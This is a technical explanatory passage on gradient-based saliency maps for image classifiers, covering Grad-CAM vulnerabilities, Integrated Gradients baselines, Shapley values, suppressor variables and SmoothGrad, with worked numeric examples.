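Take any classifier and add the same function g(x) to the score of every class:

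S′_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)

The new probability of class c is

P′_c = exp(S_c + g) / Σ_j exp(S_j + g) = exp(g)·exp(S_c) / (exp(g)·Σ_j exp(S_j)) = P_c

The factor exp(g) cancels, so every probability stays the same for every possible image. The gradient map does change:

∂S′_c/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x + ∂g/∂x

The function g can be any differentiable function. For example, it could be a weighted sum of the pixels, where the weights are the brightness values of an unrelated picture, such as a picture of a bicycle. The gradient of g is then the bicycle picture. If the weights are large enough, the bicycle dominates the gradient map for every class and every photograph, even though the classifier's predictions don't change.

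In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) tried a version of this on VGG-19, a standard ImageNet network. They summed the activations in the upper left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every class score. Before the change, Grad-CAM highlighted the ball in a photograph with a football. Afterwards, it highlighted the upper left corner, and it did the same for a maze and a dog. The change made no difference when they computed the heatmaps from the probabilities instead of the scores.

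They also showed that further training wouldn't repair the altered network. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the loss, and the loss depends only on the probabilities, which g doesn't change. An ordinary network could therefore acquire a shared component like this by accident, and minimizing the loss wouldn't remove it.

The argument shows only that a score's gradient can be unrelated to the decision. It doesn't establish how large that component is in the networks people use. This could be measured by subtracting the average of all the classes' gradient maps from the map for one class, which would remove any shared g. A shared g doesn't affect the lead that Kim and colleagues tracked, because subtracting one score from another cancels it.

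Srinivas and Fleuret asked instead why gradient maps show objects at all, if they are free to show anything. They proposed that exp(S_c(x)) is proportional to how common the image x is among images of class c. On this view, the gradient shows which changes would make the photograph more typical of its class. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a term to the training objective that pulled this implied distribution towards that of real images. The maps became more structured and did better as explanations, while weakening the match made them worse. The added term also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

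If they are right, even a clean map needs careful interpretation. It may show what gazelle photographs tend to look like, but the model's decision depends only on how the "gazelle" score compares with the other scores.

### Differentiating the probability instead

The obvious way to remove g is to differentiate the probability. The chain rule gives

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_j P_j · ∂S_j/∂x)

The probabilities P_j add up to 1, so adding ∂g/∂x to every score's gradient adds ∂g/∂x to both terms in the brackets, and the two additions cancel.

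Suppose a two-class classifier gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 0, so the probability of "cat" is 0.881. At one pixel, the derivative of the cat score is 3 and that of the dog score is 1. The derivative of the probability is 0.881 · 0.119 · (3 − 1), or about 0.21. If we add 100 times the pixel's brightness to both scores, their derivatives become 103 and 101. The pixel would then be the brightest in the map of the cat score, but the derivative of the probability would still be about 0.21.

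This fixes one problem but brings back another. As the first section explained, a probability mixes evidence for a class with evidence about its rivals, and its gradient shrinks when the network is confident. The expression in brackets equals (1 − P_c) times the gap between the derivative of the class's own score and the weighted average of its rivals' derivatives. The gradient shrinks because 1 − P_c is close to zero when the network is confident. This is mostly harmless in a picture, because 1 − P_c is the same for every pixel and the display rescales the map. The mixing is more serious, because when the network is almost sure of "gazelle", the formula reduces to a comparison with whichever classes hold the remaining probability. If that is nearly all "impala", the map shows what separates a gazelle from an impala and may leave out everything they share, including most of the animal.

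Using the probability does not get rid of speckle either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the loss depends only on the probabilities, yet its gradient can also change a great deal while the loss itself hardly changes, as happened with the zigzag function in the previous section.

### The case for taking the speckle seriously

The best evidence that the model does use the speckled pixels comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to cause an error. Smilkov and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had constructed such images using the few pixels with extreme gradients.

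An attack can also work by adding up small effects. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the average absolute derivative is 0.01. Changing one value by one grey level (1/255) then moves the class score by about 0.00004. Changing every value by one level, each in the direction that lowers the score, moves it by about 5.9, provided the derivatives stay roughly constant over the step. The combined effect of the scattered pixels can therefore exceed the winning class's lead, even though each pixel has little effect on its own.

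*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that attacks cut the accuracy of networks trained in the usual way from 96.3% to 1.6% on Imagenette and from 90.9% to 4.8% on CIFAR-10. A shared function g can't explain these drops, since it doesn't affect which class scores highest. The differences between the class scores must therefore respond to the altered pixels.

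An accurate map could also look like noise if the model relies on many weak cues. Kim and colleagues, although they argue for the by-product reading, cite research suggesting that ordinary classifiers learn many features that are only weakly correlated with the class. If 10,000 such cues each pointed to the right class 51% of the time, independently of the others, any one of them would be of little use, but a majority vote among them would be right about 98% of the time. A map that marked all 10,000 would look random to a person, yet it would accurately show what the decision was based on. Real pixels are far from independent, so the gain from combining them would be smaller in practice.

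Adversarial examples show that a network responds to changes across the speckled pixels, but not that those pixels helped it classify the original photograph. An attack changes a huge number of pixels at once, in a pattern computed from the network's own gradient, and ordinary photographs don't vary in this way.

### Training changes the speckle

Training the same network design differently can change how speckled its maps are. Smilkov and colleagues found in 2017 that adding random noise to the training images produced sharper maps, both for a classifier of handwritten digits and for Inception, an ImageNet network, though they judged sharpness by eye. If speckle came only from differentiation, or only from pooling and striding, this change in training should not have affected it.

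Adversarial training has a stronger effect. At each step, it searches for the small change to a training image that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed image. On BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues found that the maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. In the ten-pixel example, the gradient of such a network also highlighted the one informative pixel.

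They also tested photographs, where nobody knows in advance which pixels are informative. They kept only the image pixels where the gradient map was brightest, or only those where it was darkest, blacked out the rest and trained new networks on the result. With maps from ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the brightest pixels gave worse accuracy than the darkest whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. With maps from adversarially trained ResNets, the brightest pixels generally gave better accuracy. The test measures how much a new network can learn from the pixels, which isn't quite the same as what the original network relied on, but the result is still evidence against assuming that bright pixels are the informative ones in an ordinary network.

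Bhusal and colleagues measured the effect of training in more detail. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's early feature maps and adds the result back in. The table gives their results for raw gradient maps. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all the strength. Output instability compares the relative change in a map with the change in the class scores when the image is slightly altered, and lower is better. The removal score is the average fall in the network's output as the highest-ranked pixels are replaced, and higher is better. They averaged the map measures over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

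| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output instability | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
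| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two datasets of small images but barely sparser on Imagenette, perhaps because the attacks used in training there were about 25 times weaker. The maps of adversarially trained networks also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image. The smoothed version, which viewers rated highest, changed least.

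Part of the rise in output instability, which Bhusal and colleagues present as a drawback of adversarial training, may come from the formula used to measure it. The formula divides by the change in the network's scores, and adversarial training is supposed to make those scores change less when the image does. It also divides the change at each pixel by its original value in the map, and a sparse map contains many values close to zero. Both effects raise the measured instability even if the map is no less steady.

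The removal scores are the most relevant column here, and adversarial training alone changed them little. They went from 0.22 to 0.21 on one dataset and from 0.20 to 0.23 on another, and stayed the same on Imagenette. So a map can lose much of its speckle without becoming much better at finding the pixels that drive the prediction. The only large gain came from smoothing on Imagenette, and that network was almost 30 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. Retraining also produces a different classifier, so we can't use its cleaner map to determine whether the speckle in the original was meaningful.

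### Where both readings hold

The two readings would conflict only if sensitivity and information always went together, and they don't. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs with the score

S = 10·x1 + 2·x2

where x1 measures the shape of the ears and x2 is a background pixel that is just as likely to be bright for dogs as for cats. With a limited number of training photographs, a chance correlation can leave a weight of 2 on x2. The derivative of 2 is then perfectly truthful. Brightening x2 by 0.5 raises the score by 1, which may be enough to flip a close decision. As a clue to what distinguishes cats from dogs, x2 is worthless.

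Adversarial training discourages such weights. If an attacker can shift every pixel by 0.1, the weight on x2 lets them lower the score by 0.2, and it doesn't help on new photographs. But adversarial training also discourages the use of weak, genuine cues. Suppose a third pixel, x3, averages 0.52 for cats and 0.48 for dogs. A shift of 0.1 can take a typical cat from 0.52 to 0.42, a value that suggests "dog". A network that has to withstand the attack is better off ignoring x3, even though using thousands of pixels like it would improve accuracy on unaltered photographs.

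On CIFAR-10, where the training attacks could shift each value by 0.1, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. We would expect such a drop if some of the speckle in the ordinary network's maps had come from real but fragile cues. The drop doesn't prove this, because adversarial training is also a harder task for a network of the same size, and Bhusal and colleagues didn't trace the lost accuracy to particular pixels.

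## Can a dark pixel inside a bright region still matter?

People often read a saliency map by its brightest pixels and ignore the rest. In Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from December 2022, researchers checked whether a cat-and-dog classifier relied on a watermark by counting how many of the strongest 0.5% of pixels lay inside the watermark's rectangle. They used so few because most gradient values are close to zero. In a 224 by 224 image, 0.5% is 251 of the 50,176 pixels.

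A cutoff like this finds the places where the score is most sensitive, but it leaves out nearly all of the map. Even if the brightest 251 pixels were on average 20 times as strong as the others, they would hold only about 9% of the map's total strength. The cutoff also doesn't show whether a dark pixel in the middle of a bright patch, such as a black dot on a gazelle's bright ear, matters. The network may not use that pixel, or the gradient may be a poor measure of its importance.

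### Four meanings of "matters"

Whether the dark pixel matters depends on which of these quantities we have in mind:

| Meaning | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | How much the score changes when the pixel changes by a tiny amount |
| Effect of removal | How much the score changes when a baseline value replaces this pixel and nothing else |
| Share in a group | How much of the joint effect of several pixels is due to this one |
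| Class information | How much the pixel's value reveals about the true class |

A raw gradient map measures only local sensitivity. Class information, unlike the other three quantities, is a property of the photographs and their labels and doesn't depend on a trained network. The four quantities often agree, but each cause of a dark pixel described below makes at least two of them disagree.

### Saturation

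A pixel can be dark because the feature it belongs to has already had its full effect. Let x1 and x2 be two pixels on the ear, and suppose that either is enough for the ear to count in full:

f = min(1, x1 + x2)

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so darkening either pixel slightly doesn't change the score, and the gradient is (0, 0). Turning one pixel completely black doesn't change the score either, but turning both black lowers it from 1 to 0.

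*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used this function to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal fail in the same way. A network can compute it with a single ReLU, as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) that ReLU is off, so both gradients are zero. Google PAIR found a similar problem with images. Covering the watermark with a large black box changed the classifier's prediction, but covering smaller boxes one at a time on a finer grid no longer identified that corner.

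It is less clear how often saturation darkens pixels in real maps. Kim and colleagues listed it among the explanations that researchers had adopted without rigorous tests. A confident softmax shrinks the whole gradient of a class probability by the same factor, so it can't explain why one pixel is darker than its neighbour. For saturation to explain that, it must occur inside the network, and a saturated feature darkens all the pixels that feed it, as it did both pixels here.

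A saturated pixel looks dark among bright neighbours only if those neighbours also affect a part of the score that isn't saturated. For example, adding 0.5·x1 to the score gives a gradient of (0.5, 0) at (1, 1), so x1 is bright and x2 is black, although x2 can still be credited with half of the saturated part of the score.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by averaging gradients over a whole series of images, from a baseline x′ to the photograph x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives pixel i the contribution

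IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a black baseline, the image at α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integral averages the pixel's derivative as α goes from 0 to 1, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the pixel's total change.

In the saturation example, both pixels have brightness α along the path, so their sum is 2α. The gradient is (1, 1) until α reaches 0.5 and (0, 0) after that, so the average derivative for each pixel is 0.5. Multiplying this by the pixel's change in brightness, which is 1, gives each pixel a contribution of 0.5.

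The two contributions add up to 1, which is the difference between the score of the photograph and that of the black image. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = S(x) − S(x′)

It follows from the chain rule. When α rises by a small amount dα, pixel i changes by (x_i − x′_i)·dα. The score changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times the score's derivative with respect to that pixel. Adding up these small steps shows that the total change in the score equals the sum of the contributions.

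Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With five equal steps in the example, α takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only two of these come before the cap, so each pixel gets 0.4, and the total falls 20% short. With 25 steps, each pixel gets 0.48, and the total is 4% short. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference. They advise comparing the total with that difference and adding steps if the two are not close.

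Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not each pixel's share. Other routes from the baseline to the photograph, such as brightening x1 fully before changing x2, give contributions with the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single route that always gives equal contributions to two pixels with interchangeable roles and equal values.

### Pixels that match the baseline

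The factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for any pixel that has the same value as the baseline. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline therefore gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, however much it affects the network's output. Multiplying the raw gradient by the pixel's value has the same effect if black is encoded as 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. The resulting map never highlights the ball.

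Suppose the network recognises the ball by its contrast with the background:

S = x1 − x2

where x1 is a background pixel and x2 is a pixel on the ball. For a white background and a black ball, the image is (1, 0) and the score is 1. An all-black, all-white or all-grey image has a score of 0.

| Method | Background pixel | Ball pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × value | 1 | 0 |
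| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, mid-grey baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three versions of Integrated Gradients are complete, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. The grey baseline would give zero attribution to any mid-grey pixel, even though it looks like a fair compromise. If we ignore the sign, the ball is as bright as the background in the raw gradient map.

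Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no sign of any object. Black meets both conditions. They accept that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but they favour black partly because it may show edges more cleanly. In the ball example, all three baselines meet the conditions but give different answers. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what we want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they sometimes averaged the results over several baselines, each a shuffled copy of the original sequence.

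Some attribution methods are designed to give a pixel zero contribution when it is at its baseline value, a formal requirement that Sarpong and Commey (2026) list as "missingness" in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They illustrate the effect of the baseline with the score x1·x2 at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each pixel 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x1 zero and x2 the full score of 1, even though setting x1 to zero would reduce the score to zero. Each result is correct for its baseline, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions of this kind.

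The way software encodes brightness also affects which pixels appear dark in the saliency map. If it stores white as 0 and black as 1, the score's derivative only changes sign, but multiplying it by the input now hides white pixels instead of black ones. This may partly explain why Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that Integrated Gradients and other methods gave watermarks much less weight when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels.

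Multiplying the gradient by the input can add structure to the map as well as hide it. Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. A sharp dark shape in such a map may therefore be copied from the photograph.

### Max pooling

Max pooling can produce a dark pixel right next to a bright one, because it sends the whole gradient to the largest value in a window. Take two neighbouring pixels of nearly equal brightness:

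f = max(x1, x2) at (0.90, 0.89)

The gradient is (1, 0). Turning x1 black lowers the score by only 0.01, because the score then equals x2, which is 0.89. Turning x2 black doesn't change the score. Turning both black lowers it from 0.90 to zero, so together they account for the entire score.

Integrated Gradients doesn't solve this problem. As the image brightens from black, x1 stays brighter than x2, so x1 gets the full 0.90 and x2 gets nothing. Dividing the joint effect differently requires another rule, usually the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is how much restoring it raises the score, averaged over all possible orders of restoring the pixels one at a time from the baseline.

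Two pixels can be added in two orders. If x1 comes first, it adds 0.90 and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it adds 0.89 and x1 then adds 0.01. The averages are 0.455 for x1 and 0.445 for x2.

| Measure, from a black baseline | x1 = 0.90 | x2 = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removal alone | 0.01 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.445 |

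For more pixels, grouping the orders by which pixels are already present gives the general formula, as Sarpong and Commey explain:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of pixels, and the sum runs over every set S of pixels that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the score when the pixels in S have their real values and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all pixel orderings in which exactly the pixels in S come before i.

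Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to x1 because it is the smaller input and sets the output, while the Shapley value splits the score equally between x1 and x2. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

For the max-pooling example, though, there is a good reason to prefer the Shapley value if we want each pixel's share in the group. If x2 rises from 0.89 to 0.91, a change of about five grey levels that nobody can see, its contribution under Integrated Gradients jumps from 0 to 0.91, while its Shapley value only moves from 0.445 to 0.46. A measure that transfers all the credit because of such a small change is a poor guide to which parts of the picture matter.

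Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, so software has to sample the orders in which pixels are restored. Many of the partly restored images will also look unlike anything in the training data, which Sundararajan and colleagues suspect could distort the result.

In a real network, max pooling makes some pixels darker than their neighbours, but by itself it rarely turns one completely black as in the two-pixel example. Pooling usually acts on the outputs of filters, and a layer may have 64 filters, each with its own winner in every window. If the winners among four positions were random and independent, the chance that a given position lost for all 64 filters would be about one in 100 million. Overlapping filters also spread the gradient over neighbouring pixels.

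### What a contribution of zero leaves open

It would be convenient if a dark pixel in a map of contributions, such as an Integrated Gradients map, could at least be written off as one the score doesn't respond to. A single pixel is enough to show that this fails. Suppose the score is highest when the pixel is mid-grey:

S = 0.5 − |x − 0.5|

A black pixel and a white pixel both give a score of 0, so with a black baseline, completeness requires the white pixel's contribution to be S(1) − S(0) = 0. Yet darkening the pixel from 1 to 0.9 raises the score by 0.1.

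Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, both qualify. Without further assumptions, such methods are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting whether changing a pixel will raise or lower the score.

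The theorem covers every network the architecture could represent, including very odd ones, so the contributions for a typical trained network could be more informative than the worst case. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, including images. They cite a clinical-trial study that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the outcome. Their theorem shows that this inference isn't reliable in general.

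An advantage of the raw gradient is that a derivative of zero means a sufficiently small change to the pixel has almost no effect on the score. A dark pixel in an Integrated Gradients map doesn't guarantee this.

### A derivative that is zero only at this image

"Sufficiently small" can mean less than two grey levels. Suppose a pixel's effect on the score is a straight line with a faint ripple, much like the zigzag function in the second section:

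f(x) = x + 0.002·sin(500x)

The derivative is 1 + cos(500x), which swings between 0 and 2. At x = 0.4964 it is zero, so the pixel is black in the map. At x = 0.5027, less than two grey levels brighter, it is 2. Yet changing the pixel in the image from 0.4964 to black would lower the output by nearly 0.5. The pixel is dark in the map because its value happens to fall where the ripple cancels the slope.

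Smilkov and colleagues plotted how one pixel's derivatives fluctuate. Their plot suggests that some dark pixels in real maps could have this cause, but it doesn't show how many. You can check a particular pixel by adding faint noise to several copies of the image and recomputing the map for each to see whether the pixel stays dark.

The same kind of instability can make a pixel look too important. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that switches on when its input exceeds 10. As the input passes 10, the gradient times the input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, although the ReLU's output has barely risen above zero. The bias contributes −10, which accounts for the difference.

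### Darkness from the display

A pixel with nonzero derivatives can also look dark because of how software draws the map. For example, the software may add the signed derivatives for the three colours, which can cancel to zero. That zero correctly means that changing all three colours by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, but changing them by different amounts can still affect it. If the derivatives are 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue, increasing red by 0.1 and decreasing green by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. The scaling steps described in the first section can also make moderate values look almost black.

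Leaving negative values out of a saliency map can create dark areas with bright rims. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions contributed positively to the prediction and the interiors negatively. The published picture showed both, with positive contributions in green and negative ones in red. If it had shown only the positive ones, the lesions would have looked like bright rings around dark centres, even though the centres did affect the prediction.

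### Bright pixels without class information

A bright pixel may reveal nothing about the class, as the noise-patch and BlockMNIST experiments showed. This can also happen when the pixel is a suppressor variable, an input that is useless by itself but helps a model remove noise from another input.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed an example that goes back to Haufe and colleagues (2014). The class z is either 1 or −1. One input is the class plus noise, and the other is the noise alone:

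x1 = z + η
x2 = η

In a photograph, x2 could be a patch of wall that shows how brightly the room is lit, while x1 is a patch of fur whose brightness depends on both the animal and the lighting.

The model x1 − x2 equals z, so it is always right. For an animal of class −1 in a bright room with η = 1.6, x1 is 0.6, which alone would give the wrong class, but subtracting x2 gives −1. The gradient is (1, −1), so both inputs are equally bright in a map of absolute values. Yet x2 is unrelated to the class, so a classifier that used only x2 would do no better than chance.

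The effect also occurs when the two inputs' noise is only partly shared. If the noises are equally strong and have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio of 1 to −0.8, so the uninformative input is 80% as bright as the informative one in the saliency map.

Removing x2 doesn't reveal that it is uninformative, because the model's predictions depend on it. If the noise has a variance of 0.8, setting the weight of x2 to zero raises the average squared error of x1 − x2 from 0 to 0.8, while setting the weight of x1 to zero raises it to 1.8. Wilming and colleagues show that removal and random shuffling both assign importance to the suppressor.

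Haufe and colleagues proposed an alternative that does separate the two by measuring the covariance between each input and the model's output across many samples. In the example, this covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The calculation is easy if each position represents the same thing in every image, as in aligned medical scans, but in ordinary photographs the same position may show fur in one image and sky in the next.

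Wilming and colleagues tentatively propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. By this definition, the gradient wrongly marks x2 as important. But x2 does matter to someone who wants to know what would make the classifier fail, because changing the brightness of the wall changes the output. The definition matters more when people use maps to find shortcuts, such as a watermark that is more common in one class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that finding a shortcut requires recognising which features are associated with the class, and that methods which also highlight suppressors can't tell the two apart.

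A dark pixel may carry class information that the network doesn't use. If a third input is an exact copy of x1 but has a weight of zero, it is as informative as x1 but has no effect on the score. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly copies of each other, so a dark pixel on the gazelle's ear probably carries much the same information as the bright ones around it. The map itself is not evidence for this.

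### How to check a dark pixel

A dark pixel inside a bright region can still matter, because saturation, pooling, gradient fluctuations and display choices can hide its importance. But a pixel that has no effect on the network's output looks just as dark, so darkness is not evidence of importance. Telling the two apart requires running the network again on altered images, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the question is specific enough.

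A sensible start is to read the raw derivatives for red, green and blue, before they are combined or scaled. If one of them is large, the pixel looks dark because of how the map was displayed. If all are close to zero, the next step is to try larger changes to each colour, for example 1, 5 and 25 grey levels in both directions. The score may respond to a change in only one direction. In the max-pooling example, lowering x2 never changes the score, but raising it from 0.89 to 0.94 lifts the score from 0.90 to 0.94.

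This test fails under saturation, because in min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) changing x2 alone has no effect. The pixel has to be removed along with some of its neighbours, and the result compared with removing the neighbours alone. Once x1 is black, turning x2 black as well lowers the score by 1 in the saturation example and by 0.89 in the max-pooling example. Removing the pixel alone is still worth testing, because for the score x1·x2, removing x2 from the intact image reduces the score to zero, while removing it after x1 changes nothing.

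A three-by-three patch of pixels is small enough for exact Shapley values. Nine pixels can be present or absent in 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so testing them all with three baselines takes 1,536 runs of the network. A five-by-five patch has over 33 million combinations and requires sampling. If removing the whole patch has no effect, another part of the image, such as the gazelle's other ear, may be keeping the feature saturated, and the test needs a larger group of pixels.

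Testing a pixel by replacing it requires several baselines, because any one of them may match the pixel. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the unchanged score is no evidence that the pixel is irrelevant. Black, white and a blurred copy of the image are a reasonable set if at least two of them differ clearly from the pixel. The score may also drop because the altered image is unusual, which is a problem with all removal tests.

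Single pixels usually have small effects, so it helps to compare the results with those from the same tests on a few bright neighbours and some dark background pixels. If the dark pixel on the ear has no more effect than the dark background pixels, its bright surroundings are no reason to think that the network uses it.

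## Does smoothing a map reveal what matters or hide it?

Most methods for cleaning up a raw gradient map either average many gradients or change which signals pass back through the network. Both can bring out pixels that the raw map leaves dark, but they can also erase some of the network's real responses. We can't tell which has happened by how clean the map looks.

### Averaging over noisy copies

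SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, works on any trained classifier without changing it. The user makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, computes the raw gradient map of each copy and averages the maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k M_c(x + ε_k), with ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

The noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. If black is 0 and white is 1, σ is 0.1 to 0.2, or about 26 to 51 grey levels, which is plainly visible as grain. They chose this range by eye from maps of gazelle photographs and found that the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so going from 50 to 200 only halves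 the error and takes four times the computation.

The triangular-wave function from the second section shows why averaging can help. Its trend has a slope of 1, but a tiny ripple gave two neighbouring pixels derivatives of 5 and −3. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 spreads the copies of each pixel across dozens of ripples, with about half the copies on rising stretches and half on falling ones. The average slope for both pixels is therefore about (5 − 3)/2 = 1, the slope of the trend.

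With only 50 copies, the split is rarely exactly even. If 27 copies land on rising stretches and 23 on falling ones, the average is 1.32. The typical error with 50 copies is about 0.57. Some of the grain in a SmoothGrad map therefore comes from the sampling, and you can see how much by running the method again with new noise.

The noise also has to be wider than the ripple. With σ = 0.001, most copies of the first pixel stay on the same rising stretch, so the average slope is still about 4.5.

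### What the noise filters out

For smooth waves, we can calculate exactly how much survives. Let the derivative contain a component cos(ωt), where t is the pixel's brightness and ω the frequency. For a copy with noise ε,

cos(ω(t + ε)) = cos(ωt)·cos(ωε) − sin(ωt)·sin(ωε)

The average of sin(ωε) is zero, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. The average of cos(ωε) is exp(−σ²ω²/2) for Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad therefore multiplies each component by this factor, which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. The table shows the share of each wave that remains, by the number of cycles it completes between black and white.

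| Cycles from black to white | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 82% | 45% |
| 2 | 99% | 45% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Noise of 1% is enough to remove the invisible ripple in the bottom row. The recommended noise is much stronger. At σ = 0.1, it nearly erases a response that rises and falls five times between black and white, even though each cycle spans about 51 grey levels. SmoothGrad would therefore hide a network's real reaction to visible changes of that size.

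Averaging over noise damps fast waves, while differentiation amplifies them. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah and colleagues combine the two effects into a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies. The filter, ω·exp(−σ²ω²/2), peaks at frequency ω = 1/σ, or about 1.6 cycles between black and white for a noise level of σ = 0.1 and 0.8 cycles for σ = 0.2. Changing the noise level therefore changes which part of the network's response the map shows.

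Smoothing can reverse the order of two pixels, even within the recommended range. Suppose pixel A has brightness t = 0.63 and adds 0.2·sin(10t) to the score, while pixel B adds its own brightness.

| Pixel | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each ranking is right for a different size of change. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.17 for A and 0.10 for B, while brightening it by 0.3 raises the score by only 0.02 for A and 0.30 for B. A SmoothGrad map is therefore hard to interpret without its noise level. Sarpong and Commey argue that papers should report such assumptions with any heatmap.

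### The gradient of a smoothed model

With enough noisy copies of an image x, SmoothGrad gives the exact raw gradient map of a different classifier, whose score S_σ(x) is the original network's score averaged over all noisy copies of x. This is because SmoothGrad averages the gradients over the copies, and the average of the derivatives is the derivative of the average. The map therefore describes this averaged classifier rather than the network people actually use, which scores a single clean image.

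Smoothing can reveal pixels that the raw map misses. In the three-pixel network from the first section, the ReLU was off for the image (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), so the map was blank. Adding noise with σ = 0.2 to copies of the image switches the ReLU on in about 26% of them. The gradient in those copies is (6, −3, 1.5), so the average over all copies is about (1.5, −0.8, 0.4), which shows all three pixels in the right proportions.

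Saturation is harder to fix by smoothing. For the score min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), noise with σ = 0.2 brings the sum below 1 in only about one in 5,000 copies, so both pixels stay almost black in the smoothed map.

SmoothGrad can also hide a pixel that the network depends on. For example, the score S = 0.5 − |x − 0.5| is highest when the pixel x is mid-grey. At x = 0.5, half of the noisy copies have a slope of 1 and half have a slope of −1, so the average is 0, although any change to the pixel lowers the score. In their paper on spectral properties, Mehrpanah and colleagues describe how symmetric noise cancels every part of the response that is the same in both directions. They prefer to square the gradients before averaging, which would give 1 here.

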